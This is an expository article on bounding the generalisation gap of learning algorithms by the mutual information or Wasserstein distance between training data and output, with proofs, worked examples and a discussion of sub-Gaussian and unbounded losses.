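# Bounding the generalisation gap by the dependence between training data and learned output: mutual information and Wasserstein distance

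## The gap between training and expected loss, and the measures of dependence

A learning algorithm takes a finite set of examples and returns a rule, or hypothesis, for new cases of the same kind. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, illustrate this with medical records. Each record lists two biological markers and whether the patient has a certain disease, and the algorithm returns a rule that predicts the disease from the markers. Such a rule usually does better on the records it was learned from than on those of new patients. This difference in performance is the generalisation gap, and generalisation theory is the search for guarantees on its size.

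Under one family of guarantees, the less the learned rule depends on the particular training examples, the smaller the gap between training and expected loss must be. Stating this precisely requires some notation, one identity and a way to measure dependence.

Let Z_1, …, Z_n be independent examples with a common law μ, which the learner does not know. Together they form the sample S = (Z_1, …, Z_n). A loss function ℓ(w,z) gives the cost of hypothesis w on example z. In classification the cost is typically 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; in regression it is often the squared error. Every hypothesis w then has two averages:

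- the expected risk, L_μ(w) = E ℓ(w,Z), where Z is a fresh draw from μ;
- the empirical risk, L_S(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w,Z_i), the average loss on the sample.

The learner wants a small expected risk but can only compute the empirical one.

The algorithm itself is a conditional law P(W|S). For each possible sample it gives a probability distribution over hypotheses, and the output W is a draw from that distribution. A deterministic algorithm is the special case in which the distribution puts all its mass on one hypothesis. The generalisation gap is L_μ(W) − L_S(W). It is random, since both S and W are, and its average over both is the expected gap. By definition

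E L_μ(W) = E L_S(W) + expected gap,

so a small gap is only half of what a learner needs. An algorithm that always returns the same hypothesis has an expected gap of exactly zero and may be useless.

### Where the gap comes from

If the hypothesis w is fixed in advance, L_S(w) is an average of n independent terms, each with mean L_μ(w), so the law of large numbers applies. Alabdulmohsin (2016) points out in *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning* that when the hypothesis depends on the sample, the terms ℓ(W,Z_i) are no longer independent and the law no longer applies.

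A lookup table shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the inputs are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so that no two coincide, and each label is the toss of a fair coin, independent of the input. The algorithm stores all n training pairs. It returns the stored label for any input in the table and 0 for any other input. The training error is 0, but the table is right only half the time on new inputs, so the expected risk and the gap are both 1/2 for every n. On a second sample that wasn't used to build the table, the error is 1/2 on average, which equals the expected risk. The training error is misleading only because the table depends on the training sample.

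The gap is smaller when the output depends on only part of the training data. If the algorithm stores only k of the n pairs, it gets those k right and, on average, half of the others, so the average training error is (n − k)/(2n) and the expected gap is k/(2n). With n = 1,000 and k = 100, the expected gap is 0.05.

The comparison with a second sample works for every algorithm. Let S′ have the same law as S but be independent of W. Then

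expected gap = E L_{S′}(W) − E L_S(W).

The expected generalisation gap is the output's average loss on an independent sample minus its average loss on its own training sample. Since S′ is independent of W, conditioning on W = w leaves the law of S′ unchanged, so the average of L_{S′}(w) is L_μ(w). Averaging over w gives E L_{S′}(W) = E L_μ(W), and subtracting E L_S(W) from both sides gives the identity.

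Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, read the identity as a statement about a single function, f(s,w) = L_s(w), and two laws. The joint law P_{S,W} describes samples with the outputs they actually produced. Under the product law P_S ⊗ P_W, sample and output keep their marginal laws but are independent. The expected gap is the difference between the averages of f under the two laws. A bound therefore needs a measure of how far apart the laws are and a limit on how much that difference can change the average of f.

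Bounding the gap by the dependence between S and W differs from uniform convergence, which bounds the largest gap over a whole class of hypotheses and so holds for any algorithm that chooses from the class. For classifiers, uniform bounds usually use the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. The joint law of S and W changes with the algorithm and with μ, so a bound that uses it can be small for one algorithm and large for another on the same class.

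### Measuring how far apart two laws are

*Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025), the standard survey of the field, covers many such measures. The most important here are KL divergence, total variation and the Wasserstein distance.

**KL divergence**, or relative entropy, is the average under P of the log density ratio:

D(P‖Q) = E_P [log (dP/dQ)], which for discrete laws is Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)).

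The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when P = Q and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of the arguments matters. For example, if P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads three times in four, then D(P‖Q) = ½ log(2/3) + ½ log 2 ≈ 0.144 nats, while D(Q‖P) ≈ 0.131 nats. The divergence is infinite if P gives positive probability to an outcome that is impossible under Q, as when Q always lands heads and P lands tails with probability one in a million.

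**Mutual information** is the KL divergence between the two laws in the identity:

I(S;W) = D(P_{S,W} ‖ P_S ⊗ P_W).

The mutual information I(S;W) is zero exactly when S and W are independent. For example, let X be a fair bit and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability ε. Then I(X;Y) is log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats when ε = 0, 0.368 nats when ε = 0.1, and zero when ε = 1/2. When W takes finitely many values, I(S;W) = H(W) − H(W|S), where H(W) is the entropy, the average of log(1/P(W)), and H(W|S) is the average entropy that remains in W once S is known. So if an algorithm has only m possible outputs, I(S;W) is at most log m nats, however large the sample is.

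With continuous outputs there is no such ceiling. Suppose the lookup table stores just one pair out of 1,000. Its expected gap is 0.0005, but I(S;W) = ∞ because the table contains a real number that also occurs in the sample, an event that has probability one under the joint law and zero under the product law. Hellström and colleagues note that I(S;W) is also infinite when a deterministic algorithm turns continuous data into a continuous hypothesis, and a bound in terms of I(S;W) is then useless.

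**Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, or equivalently ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. For the two coins above, it is 1/4. It is at most 1, and equals 1 when P and Q have no outcomes in common.

The **Wasserstein distance** needs a distance ρ between outcomes. A coupling of P and Q is a joint law for a pair (X,Y) in which X has law P and Y has law Q. It amounts to a plan for moving probability mass from one arrangement to the other, and

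𝕎(P,Q) = the smallest value of E ρ(X,Y) over all couplings.

(The doubled letter distinguishes the distance from the output W.) For the two coins above, with tails at 0 and heads at 1, one coupling is to toss them independently. They then disagree half the time, so the average distance between them is 1/2. A better plan leaves all the mass on heads where it is and moves a quarter of the total mass from tails to heads, which reduces the average distance to 1/4. No plan does better, because heads must gain that quarter. This equals the total variation between the coins, as the Wasserstein distance always does when any two distinct points are at distance 1.

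On the real line the measures come apart:

| P | Q | D(P‖Q) | Total variation | 𝕎(P,Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 with probability 3/4, else 0 | 0.144 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | always 1 | ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always 0 | always 0.01 | ∞ | 1 | 0.01 |
| normal, mean 0, s.d. 1 | normal, mean 0.1, s.d. 1 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| normal, mean 0, s.d. 0.01 | normal, mean 0.1, s.d. 0.01 | 50 | almost 1 | 0.1 |

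The last two rows have the same shift of 0.1 and the same Wasserstein distance, but the KL divergence rises from 0.005 to 50 as the noise shrinks. KL divergence depends only on the ratio of densities, so it ignores how far apart outcomes are. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues introduce the Wasserstein distance for this reason, because two hypotheses with nearly the same parameters often have nearly the same loss, and a measure that accounts for geometry can use that. They consider the mathematics more involved, however.

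Each measure also needs its own assumption about the function being averaged. If f has values between 0 and 1, its averages under P and Q differ by at most the total variation; the extreme case is an f that equals 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 elsewhere. If f changes by no more than ρ(x,y) between any two points x and y (a Lipschitz condition), its averages differ by at most 𝕎(P,Q). For KL divergence the usual assumption is that f is sub-Gaussian, meaning that for some σ

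log E exp(λ(X − EX)) ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real λ,

where X is the value of f at a random point with law Q, so that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ.

### Two rules for calculating with information

By the data processing inequality, if V is computed from W alone, perhaps with fresh randomness, then I(S;V) ≤ I(S;W). Rounding a model's parameters or setting the small ones to zero therefore cannot increase the mutual information. The inequality also holds for total variation, and Alabdulmohsin uses that version in *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization* (2015) to suggest two ways of improving the bound on the gap, which are post-processing the hypothesis and adding noise to the training examples before learning. He warns that the empirical risk may rise as a result, so the expected risk need not fall. The Wasserstein distance does not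 satisfy the inequality in general, since multiplying every outcome by ten multiplies the distance by ten.

The chain rule splits information into instalments. Write I(X;Y|Z) for the conditional mutual information, the information between X and Y once Z is known, averaged over Z. Then I(X,Y;W) = I(X;W) + I(Y;W|X), and for a whole sample

I(S;W) = I(Z_1;W) + I(Z_2;W|Z_1) + … + I(Z_n;W|Z_1, …, Z_{n−1}).

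The conditioning is essential. Let Z_1 and Z_2 be fair bits, and let W be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. W is independent of each bit separately, but once Z_1 is known, W determines Z_2, so the two terms in the chain rule are 0 and log 2. The rule can also split the output. If training produces W_1 and then W_2, the mutual information between S and the pair is I(S;W_1) + I(S;W_2|W_1), so a long training run can be analysed one step at a time. The chain rule is much of the appeal of KL divergence, because other measures built on density ratios, such as total variation, do not satisfy it in general.

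### Where the approach came from

The idea developed in statistics, from a concern about analysts who look at their data before deciding what to report. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, imagine a researcher, Alice, who has the weights of 1,000 people at three points in time and their expression levels for 2,000 genes. Alice reports the gene that correlates most strongly with weight change. That correlation will tend to be smaller in a repeat study, because the top gene out of 2,000 probably ranked first partly by luck.

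Suppose an analyst has m statistics φ_1, …, φ_m with true means μ_1, …, μ_m, chooses an index T after seeing the data, and reports φ_T. Russo and Zou bound the bias E[φ_T − μ_T] in terms of the mutual information between T and the statistics. If the analyst fixes T beforehand, the bias and the mutual information are both zero. If the statistics are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, and the analyst reports the largest, the mutual information is log m (7.6 nats for m = 2,000), and the ratio of the bound to the true bias approaches 1 as m grows. Smith's *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) reviews a wider literature with the same conclusion, that limiting what earlier stages of an analysis reveal about the data limits the bias of later ones.

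Alabdulmohsin's 2015 paper addressed learning directly. It measured the output's dependence on one randomly chosen training example rather than the whole sample, using total variation instead of KL divergence. For losses between 0 and 1, he showed that the expected gap is at most the total variation between the joint law of output and example and the product of their separate laws. This dependence can be small even for a deterministic algorithm. For the average of 100 fair coin tosses, it is about 0.04. For the lookup table that stores k of n pairs, it is k/n, twice the true gap, whereas the mutual information with the sample was infinite. The paper assumes bounded losses and, for simplicity, countable sets of examples and hypotheses.

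Hellström and colleagues trace the information-theoretic approach to work by Zhang in 2006. They find the core of the argument earlier, in the PAC-Bayesian literature of the late 1990s, which uses KL divergence to bound the gap with high probability.

Xu and Raginsky explicitly linked Russo and Zou's problem to learning. If φ_i is the empirical risk of hypothesis i and T is the index of the hypothesis that the algorithm returns, then the bias is the expected gap with its sign reversed. Russo and Zou allowed only finitely many hypotheses. Xu and Raginsky removed that limit and replaced the collection of empirical risks with the sample itself. The resulting mutual information, I(S;W), is never smaller than Russo and Zou's, but it is often much easier to calculate. Under a sub-Gaussian assumption, it bounds the expected gap by a constant times √(I(S;W)/n).

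## How mutual information bounds the gap

Assume that for every hypothesis w the loss ℓ(w,Z) on a fresh example is sub-Gaussian with the same parameter σ. Xu and Raginsky then show that

|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n).

A loss that always lies between a and b meets the assumption with σ = (b − a)/2 for any distribution μ. For losses between 0 and 1, σ = 1/2 and the bound is √(I(S;W)/(2n)). Making the sample four times as large halves the bound if the mutual information stays the same.

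The proof first replaces the joint distribution of sample and output with the product distribution, which adds a KL divergence term to the bound. It then shows that the gap is rarely far from zero under the product distribution. Hellström and colleagues find the same two steps in most later bounds.

### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

The replacement uses an inequality that holds for any two laws P and Q and any function F for which E_Q e^F is finite:

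D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P F − log E_Q e^F.

To prove the inequality, let Q_F be the distribution whose density relative to Q is e^F / E_Q e^F. Then log(dQ_F/dQ) = F − log E_Q e^F, and the average of this under P is the right-hand side. Subtracting that average from D(P‖Q) leaves D(P‖Q_F), which is nonnegative because it is a KL divergence. The two sides are equal when Q_F = P, which happens when F is log(dP/dQ) plus a constant.

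In the earlier example of two coins, P is fair and Q lands heads three times in four, so D(P‖Q) ≈ 0.144. If F is 1 on tails and 0 on heads, the right-hand side is 0.5 − log(0.75 + 0.25e) ≈ 0.143. Raising F on tails to log 3 ≈ 1.1 makes the right-hand side exactly D(P‖Q).

The formula bounds E_P F by the divergence plus a term that involves only Q, so it is useful when averages are hard to calculate under P but easy under Q.

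### The proof

Let P be the joint law of S and W and let Q be the product law. Write S̄ and W̄ for a sample and an output with the same separate laws as S and W but independent of each other. The function to average is the gap itself,

g(s,w) = L_μ(w) − L_s(w),

and its mean under the joint law is the expected gap. Setting F = λg in the formula gives, for any real λ,

λ · (expected gap) ≤ I(S;W) + log E exp(λ g(S̄,W̄)).

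Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues interpret the mutual information here as the penalty for treating the output as independent of the data, and the logarithm as a measure of how tightly the gap would concentrate around zero if the output were independent.

To bound the logarithm, fix w. Then g(S̄,w) is the average of the n independent terms L_μ(w) − ℓ(w,Z_i), each with mean zero. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, so

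E exp(λ g(S̄,w)) = Π E exp((λ/n)(L_μ(w) − ℓ(w,Z_i))) ≤ [exp(λ²σ²/(2n²))]ⁿ = exp(λ²σ²/(2n)).

The right-hand side is the same for every w, so the bound still holds after averaging over W̄. Each of the n examples contributes λ²σ²/(2n²) to the exponent, for a total of λ²σ²/(2n), which shrinks as the sample size grows if λ is fixed.

For λ > 0, combining the two steps gives

expected gap ≤ I(S;W)/λ + λσ²/(2n).

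As λ increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = √(2n I(S;W))/σ, where it is √(2σ² I(S;W)/n). Repeating the argument with negative λ bounds the gap from below, which completes the proof. If I(S;W) = 0, letting λ shrink to zero shows that the expected gap is zero.

Suppose an algorithm chooses one of 1,000 hypotheses using 10,000 examples, with losses between 0 and 1. Then I(S;W) ≤ log 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats. The best λ is about 743, each of the two terms is about 0.0093, and the expected gap is at most 0.019. With a million hypotheses the bound rises to just 0.026, because it depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm.

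Calculating I(S;W) exactly requires P_W, the law of W averaged over all possible samples, which depends on the unknown μ. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that the proof works if W̄ has any law Q on hypotheses, as long as Q is chosen without looking at the data. The average of D(P(W|S)‖Q) over samples then replaces I(S;W) in the bound, and this average exceeds I(S;W) by D(P_W‖Q). A learner can calculate D(P(W|S)‖Q) for the sample at hand, and minimising the empirical risk plus a multiple of this divergence gives the Gibbs algorithm, a well-known randomised method.

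### Why the function must be centred

Xu and Raginsky's own proof goes through a more general result, the decoupling lemma. Let X and Y be any two variables, and let X̄ and Ȳ be independent copies of them. If f(X̄,Ȳ) is sub-Gaussian with parameter τ, then

|E f(X,Y) − E f(X̄,Ȳ)| ≤ √(2τ² I(X;Y)).

The Donsker–Varadhan formula with F = λf gives I(X;Y) − λΔ + λ²τ²/2 ≥ 0 for every λ, where Δ is the difference between the two means. Since this quadratic in λ is never negative, its discriminant is at most zero, so Δ² ≤ 2τ² I(X;Y).

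The lemma is correct, but Xu and Raginsky make a slip in applying it. They take f(s,w) = L_s(w), the empirical risk without L_μ(w) subtracted. They infer that L_S̄(W̄) is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ/√n because L_S(w) is for each fixed w, but this doesn't follow. The definition of sub-Gaussianity compares a variable with its mean, which is L_μ(w) when w is fixed. When W̄ is random, the mean is taken over all hypotheses as well, so differences between good and bad hypotheses add to the spread.

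Suppose every label is 1. One hypothesis always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and the algorithm returns each of them half the time. The first hypothesis always has empirical risk 0, and the second always has empirical risk 1. But L_S̄(W̄) is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its sub-Gaussian parameter is 1/2 however large n is. With that parameter, the lemma gives only the bound √(I(S;W)/2), which does not shrink as the sample grows.

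*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (2019) identifies the slip and gives a more extreme counterexample. Let f(s,w) = w + s, let S̄ be a standard normal variable, and let W̄ follow the Cauchy law, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. For every fixed w, f(S̄,w) is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1, yet f(S̄,W̄) does not even have a mean. The paper explains the failure by analogy with the variance formula

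Var L_S̄(W̄) = E[Var(L_S̄(W̄) | W̄)] + Var L_μ(W̄).

The faulty step includes the first term, which is at most σ²/n, but omits the second. The second term is zero only if all the hypotheses that the algorithm returns have the same expected risk, in which case using the data to choose among them would not lower that risk.

Centring repairs the argument because, for every w, the function g(s,w) = L_μ(w) − L_s(w) has mean zero under the law of S̄, so averaging over W̄ does not increase the sub-Gaussian parameter. The theorem is therefore true as Xu and Raginsky stated it. The uncentred step still appears in later work, including a proof in *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024), where the same repair works. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) avoids the confusion by stating separate results for losses that are sub-Gaussian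 for each fixed hypothesis and those that are sub-Gaussian under the product law.

### Information in the empirical risks alone

The proof uses the sample only through the empirical risks. Let Λ(S) be the list of the values L_S(w) for all hypotheses w. Since g depends on S only through Λ(S), the same argument gives the version that goes back to Russo and Zou:

|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(Λ(S);W)/n).

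This bound is never larger than the one with I(S;W). The list Λ(S) is a function of S, so by the data processing inequality I(Λ(S);W) ≤ I(S;W). The two are equal if the algorithm uses the sample only through the empirical risks, as when it returns the hypothesis with the smallest empirical risk and breaks ties at random.

A bound based on the whole data set can be much looser than one based only on the sample averages. In one of Russo and Zou's examples, an analyst has n measurements of each of m biological markers, picks the marker whose measurements vary most, and reports its average. If all the measurements are independent normal variables with the same distribution, the sample averages are independent of the sample variances. The choice of marker then has zero mutual information with the averages, and the reported average is unbiased. But the choice is a function of the data and is equally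 likely to be any marker, so its mutual information with the data is log m. With m = 1,000, n = 100 and standard deviation σ = 1, the bound is 0.37 using the whole data set and zero using the averages.

Russo and Zou avoid the centring problem by treating each possible choice separately. In learning terms, let Δ_w be the difference between L_μ(w) and the average of L_S(w) over samples on which the algorithm returns w. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the law of L_S(w) with and without the condition W = w shows that the KL divergence between the two is at least nΔ_w²/(2σ²). Averaging over w gives E Δ_W² ≤ 2σ² I(Λ(S);W)/n. This is slightly stronger than the theorem, because positive and negative values of Δ_w cannot cancel in a mean square.

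Even this version can be loose. Russo and Zou imagine an analyst who uses the value of one statistic to decide which of m − 1 others to report. If the statistics are independent of each other, the report is unbiased, but the mutual information can be as large as log(m − 1), because the choice depends on the first statistic, which the analyst does not report.

### The absolute gap

The expected gap can be zero even when the gap is always large. Fix n inputs and let their labels be independent fair coin tosses. Russo and Zou treat classification this way, calculating the expected risk over fresh labels for the same inputs. The proof above still works because it only needs the n losses to be independent for each fixed hypothesis. An algorithm that stores every label has a gap of 1/2 and a mutual information of n log 2, so the bound is √(log 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59. Now suppose the algorithm also tosses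 its own fair coin and reverses every stored label on tails. Its training error is 0 on heads and 1 on tails, while its expected risk is 1/2 either way, so the gap is +1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability and averages zero.

Xu and Raginsky bound the average size of the gap, whatever its sign:

E|L_μ(W) − L_S(W)| ≤ √(2σ² (I(S;W) + log 2)/n).

The extra log 2 comes from the sign of the gap. Let R be +1 when the gap is positive and −1 otherwise, so that |g(S,W)| = R·g(S,W). The earlier proof applies with the pair (W,R) as the output, because for fixed w and r the function r·g(S̄,w) satisfies the same exponential-moment bound as before. This replaces I(S;W) with I(S;W,R). By the chain rule, I(S;W,R) = I(S;W) + I(S;R|W), and the last term is at most log 2 because R has only two values.

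For the algorithm that sometimes reverses its labels, I(S;W) = (n − 1) log 2, so this bound is again 0.59, while the true average is 1/2. For the choice among 1,000 hypotheses with 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.0195, slightly above the 0.019 bound on the expected gap. Russo and Zou's earlier bound on the absolute error is σ/√n plus a constant, at most 36, times √(2σ²I/n). With the constant at 36, it gives 0.67 in the same example.

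When I(S;W) = 0, the new bound is about 1.18σ/√n. It has to be positive because the average loss of even a fixed hypothesis fluctuates from sample to sample. For normally distributed losses, the average size of this fluctuation is 0.80σ/√n. By Markov's inequality, a bound on the expected absolute gap also limits the probability of a large gap, though sharper tail guarantees exist.

### Mutual information as bits taken from the data

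For discrete data, I(S;W) = H(S) − H(S|W). This is the average number of nats that knowing the hypothesis W saves in writing down the training set S. Dividing by log 2 converts it to bits. An output that reveals one fair-coin label and nothing else about the data carries one bit, while the output of the algorithm that stores all n labels carries n bits.

I(S;W) counts only information about the chance features of the particular sample, because μ is held fixed. If a pattern is so strong that every sample leads to the same hypothesis, I(S;W) is zero, even if that hypothesis contains a lot of information about the world. Suppose the algorithm with 1,000 hypotheses returns one of them 99% of the time and otherwise picks uniformly at random from the rest. The entropy of W is then 0.125 nats instead of 6.9, and the bound for 10,000 examples falls from 0.019 to 0.0025. Russo and Zou observed this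 effect in a simulation with 1,000 normal statistics, all but one of which had mean zero. As they raised the mean of the remaining statistic from 1 to 4, both the entropy of the choice and its bias fell.

Hellström and colleagues warn against interpreting mutual information too literally as bits of information. In communication theory, it is exactly the rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages reliably. It appears in the bound on the gap only because the proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula to change from one probability distribution to another, and other ways of making that change lead to other measures of dependence. The example of choosing a marker by variance supports the warning, since the choice carried log m nats of information about the data but caused no bias.

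For losses between 0 and 1, the bound reaches 1 when I(S;W) = 2n, or about 2.9 bits per training example, and is vacuous beyond that. Large models can easily exceed this limit. A million parameters stored as 32-bit numbers have an entropy of at most 32 million bits, or 22 million nats. If I(S;W) equals that maximum and n = 60,000, the size of several standard image data sets, the bound is 13.6. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take more than a billion examples.

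The entropy limit is crude because a model need not use all its bits to record the data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random tokens, which have no pattern to learn and can only be memorised. Storage levelled off at about 3.8 bits per parameter in 32-bit arithmetic and 3.5 bits in 16-bit arithmetic, so doubling the precision added very little. The figure depends on the set-up, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fitted about 0.78 bits per parameter for Transformers trained on random labels. These are amounts stored in experiments, not proven upper limits, and a model trained on natural data may store less. The table shows the bound for a million parameters and 60,000 examples at these and other values of bits per parameter.

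| Bits about the data per parameter | I(S;W) in nats | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (limit set by the number format) | 22,200,000 | 13.6 |
| 3.83 (random tokens, 32-bit) | 2,650,000 | 4.7 |
| 0.78 (random labels) | 544,000 | 2.1 |
| 0.17 | 120,000 | 1 |
| 0.0017 | 1,200 | 0.1 |

The bound would be vacuous at either measured level. For it to guarantee a gap below 0.1, the parameters would have to contain less than 1/400 of the smaller measured amount of information.

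### Deterministic algorithms with continuous output

If parameters are real numbers rather than 32-bit approximations, entropy no longer gives a finite bound on the mutual information. Let W be a deterministic function of S with a continuous law. Divide the possible outputs into k cells of equal probability, and let V be the number of the cell that contains W. V is computed from W, so I(S;W) ≥ I(S;V) = H(V) − H(V|S). The cells are equally likely, so H(V) = log k, and H(V|S) = 0 because S determines W, which determines V. Therefore I(S;W) is at least log k for every k, so it is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses such a partition to show that the mutual information between the input and output of a deep network is infinite when both are continuous.

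This affects algorithms that generalise very well. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) gives the example of learning a threshold. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the label is 1 when the input is at least 1/2. The algorithm returns the smallest training input labelled 1 as its estimate of the threshold. It makes no training errors and errs on new inputs only when they fall between 1/2 and its estimate. That interval has an average length of about 1/(n + 1), so with 10,000 examples the expected gap is about 0.0001. But the output is an exact copy of one training input, so I(S;W) is infinite, as it was for the lookup table that stored a single pair.

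Rounding the output makes the mutual information finite. If the hypotheses are d-dimensional vectors of length at most B, Xu and Raginsky replace each with the nearest member of a finite set chosen so that no vector moves by more than 1/√n. The set needs at most (2B√(dn))^d vectors, so I(S;W) ≤ d log(2B√(dn)). With d = 10, B = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 64 nats, and the bound on the gap is 0.057 for losses between 0 and 1. This bound applies to the rounded hypothesis and carries over to the original only if such small changes in the parameters have little effect on the loss.

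Adding noise to the output also keeps the mutual information finite. If the output is the average of n normal examples plus independent normal noise, a formula that Russo and Zou use gives I(S;W) = ½ log(1 + β), where β is the variance of the average divided by the variance of the noise. With equal variances, this is 0.35 nats. If the noise's standard deviation is a thousand times smaller than the average's, it is 6.9 nats, the same as for a free choice among 1,000 hypotheses. The information grows slowly as the noise shrinks and becomes infinite only when there is no noise.

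These small amounts add up in high dimensions. If a million parameters vary independently from sample to sample, and each receives noise whose variance equals its sampling variance, I(S;W) is about 350,000 nats, and with 60,000 examples the bound is 1.7. The bound falls below 1 only when the noise variance is more than about 3.7 times the sampling variance.

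## What the sub-Gaussian assumption does, and what can replace it

The bound √(2σ²I(S;W)/n) depends on the spread and tails of the loss only through σ. The proof uses the sub-Gaussian assumption in a single step, to bound the cumulant-generating function, which is the logarithm of an exponential moment. For a fixed hypothesis w this function is

K_w(t) = log E exp(t(L_μ(w) − ℓ(w,Z))).

Suppose K_w(t) ≤ ψ(t) for every w and every t between 0 and some limit b. Because the n examples are independent, log E exp(λg(S̄,w)) equals nK_w(λ/n), which is at most nψ(λ/n). Putting this into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and writing t = λ/n gives

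expected gap ≤ (I(S;W)/n + ψ(t))/t for every t between 0 and b.

Whatever the tails of the loss, the bound depends on the sample size only through the information per example, I(S;W)/n. Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, ψ(t) = σ²t²/2, and optimising over t recovers the bound √(2σ²I(S;W)/n). The square root, and therefore the factor 1/√n, comes from ψ being quadratic.

Near t = 0, the cumulant-generating function of most losses is approximately quadratic, equal to half the variance times t². This is one of the standard facts that Banerjee and Montúfar (2021) collect in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*. When the information per example is small, the best t is also small, and losses with quite different tails give nearly the same bound. The sub-Gaussian assumption extends the quadratic shape to all t.

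### Bounded and unbounded losses

By Hoeffding's lemma, any loss between a and b is sub-Gaussian with σ = (b − a)/2, the value used earlier. The second derivative of K_w at t is the variance of the loss when μ is reweighted in proportion to exp(−tℓ(w,z)). A variable between a and b has variance at most (b − a)²/4, which it reaches when it takes each endpoint with probability 1/2. Integrating twice from t = 0, where K_w and its slope are both zero, gives K_w(t) ≤ (b − a)²t²/8, which is the sub-Gaussian condition for this σ.

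For an unbounded loss, the condition also restricts the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantee covers only the laws μ under which the loss satisfies the condition. Squared error on normal data fails it, because if Z is normal with variance 1, E exp(t(w − Z)²) is infinite for every w and every t ≥ 1/2.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It has no upper limit, because that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) notes that a finite loss in an experiment does not establish the sub-Gaussian condition. Consider logistic regression with a standard normal input x, a label y that is +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, and loss log(1 + exp(−wxy)). The loss is sub-Gaussian for each w, but its standard deviation grows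 roughly as 0.58|w|, so no single σ works for every w unless the weights are bounded.

One fix is to keep every predicted probability above some minimum. With a minimum of 0.001, the loss lies between 0 and 6.9, so σ ≈ 3.5. The bound for a choice among 1,000 hypotheses with 10,000 examples then rises from 0.019 to 0.13. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, report that clipping the loss before training can make the trained model worse. They also tried minimising PAC-Bayesian bounds designed for unbounded losses. On CIFAR-10, a data set of images in ten classes, the sub-Gaussian bound on a convolutional network's expected loss was 5.17, and a bound for losses with more general tails was 5.08. Both were well above the network's test loss before training, which was 2.30, and training hardly lowered either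 bound.

### A fixed hypothesis or a random one

Instead of requiring ℓ(w,Z) to be sub-Gaussian with the same σ for every fixed w, one can require it of ℓ(W̄,Z̄), where W̄ and Z̄ are independent and have the laws of the output and of one example. In *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, Bu, Zou and Veeravalli show that either condition is enough. They write the expected gap as the average over i of E ℓ(W̄,Z̄) − E ℓ(W,Z_i) and apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to one example at a time. The result is

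|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ²I(W;Z_i)),

where I(W;Z_i), the single-sample information, is the mutual information between the output and one training example. These terms add up to at most I(S;W), so the bound never exceeds √(2σ²I(S;W)/n).

Neither condition implies the other. The earlier Cauchy example, with loss w + z, meets the condition for each fixed w but not for a random one. The loss ℓ(w,z) = wz does the reverse when Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability and W is standard normal. For fixed w the loss is ±w, whose sub-Gaussian parameter is |w|, so no single σ works for every w. But the product of independent W̄ and Z̄ is standard normal, so the condition for a random hypothesis holds with σ = 1.

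Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, give a more practical case. The data lie in an interval of length 1 at an unknown position, the algorithm returns their average, and the loss is squared error. The average lies in the same interval, so the loss never exceeds 1 and σ = 1/2 suffices, even though the loss is unbounded over all real w. They add that checking such a condition requires knowing both μ and the algorithm, and that someone who knows both may be able to bound the expected risk directly. Conditions on every fixed w therefore remain common, and *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses one for unbounded losses.

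### Other tails

The argument works for any convex ψ with ψ(0) = ψ′(0) = 0. Write Δ for the expected gap and suppose it is positive. The first inequality of this section rearranges to tΔ − ψ(t) ≤ I(S;W)/n for every t. The largest value of the left-hand side is the convex conjugate of ψ at Δ,

ψ*(Δ) = sup_t (tΔ − ψ(t)).

Since ψ* is increasing, it has an inverse, and

expected gap ≤ ψ*⁻¹(I(S;W)/n), where ψ*⁻¹(y) = inf_t (y + ψ(t))/t.

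Banerjee and Montúfar prove this version for the whole sample, and Bu, Zou and Veeravalli prove the corresponding one for single examples.

The conjugate ψ* also appears in Chernoff's inequality. For a fixed hypothesis, the probability that the training loss falls short of the expected risk by x or more is at most exp(−nψ*(x)). The information bound is the x at which this limit equals exp(−I(S;W)). For a free choice among 1,000 hypotheses, exp(−I(S;W)) is 1/1,000, so the information bound, 0.019, is the shortfall at which Chernoff's limit is 1/1,000.

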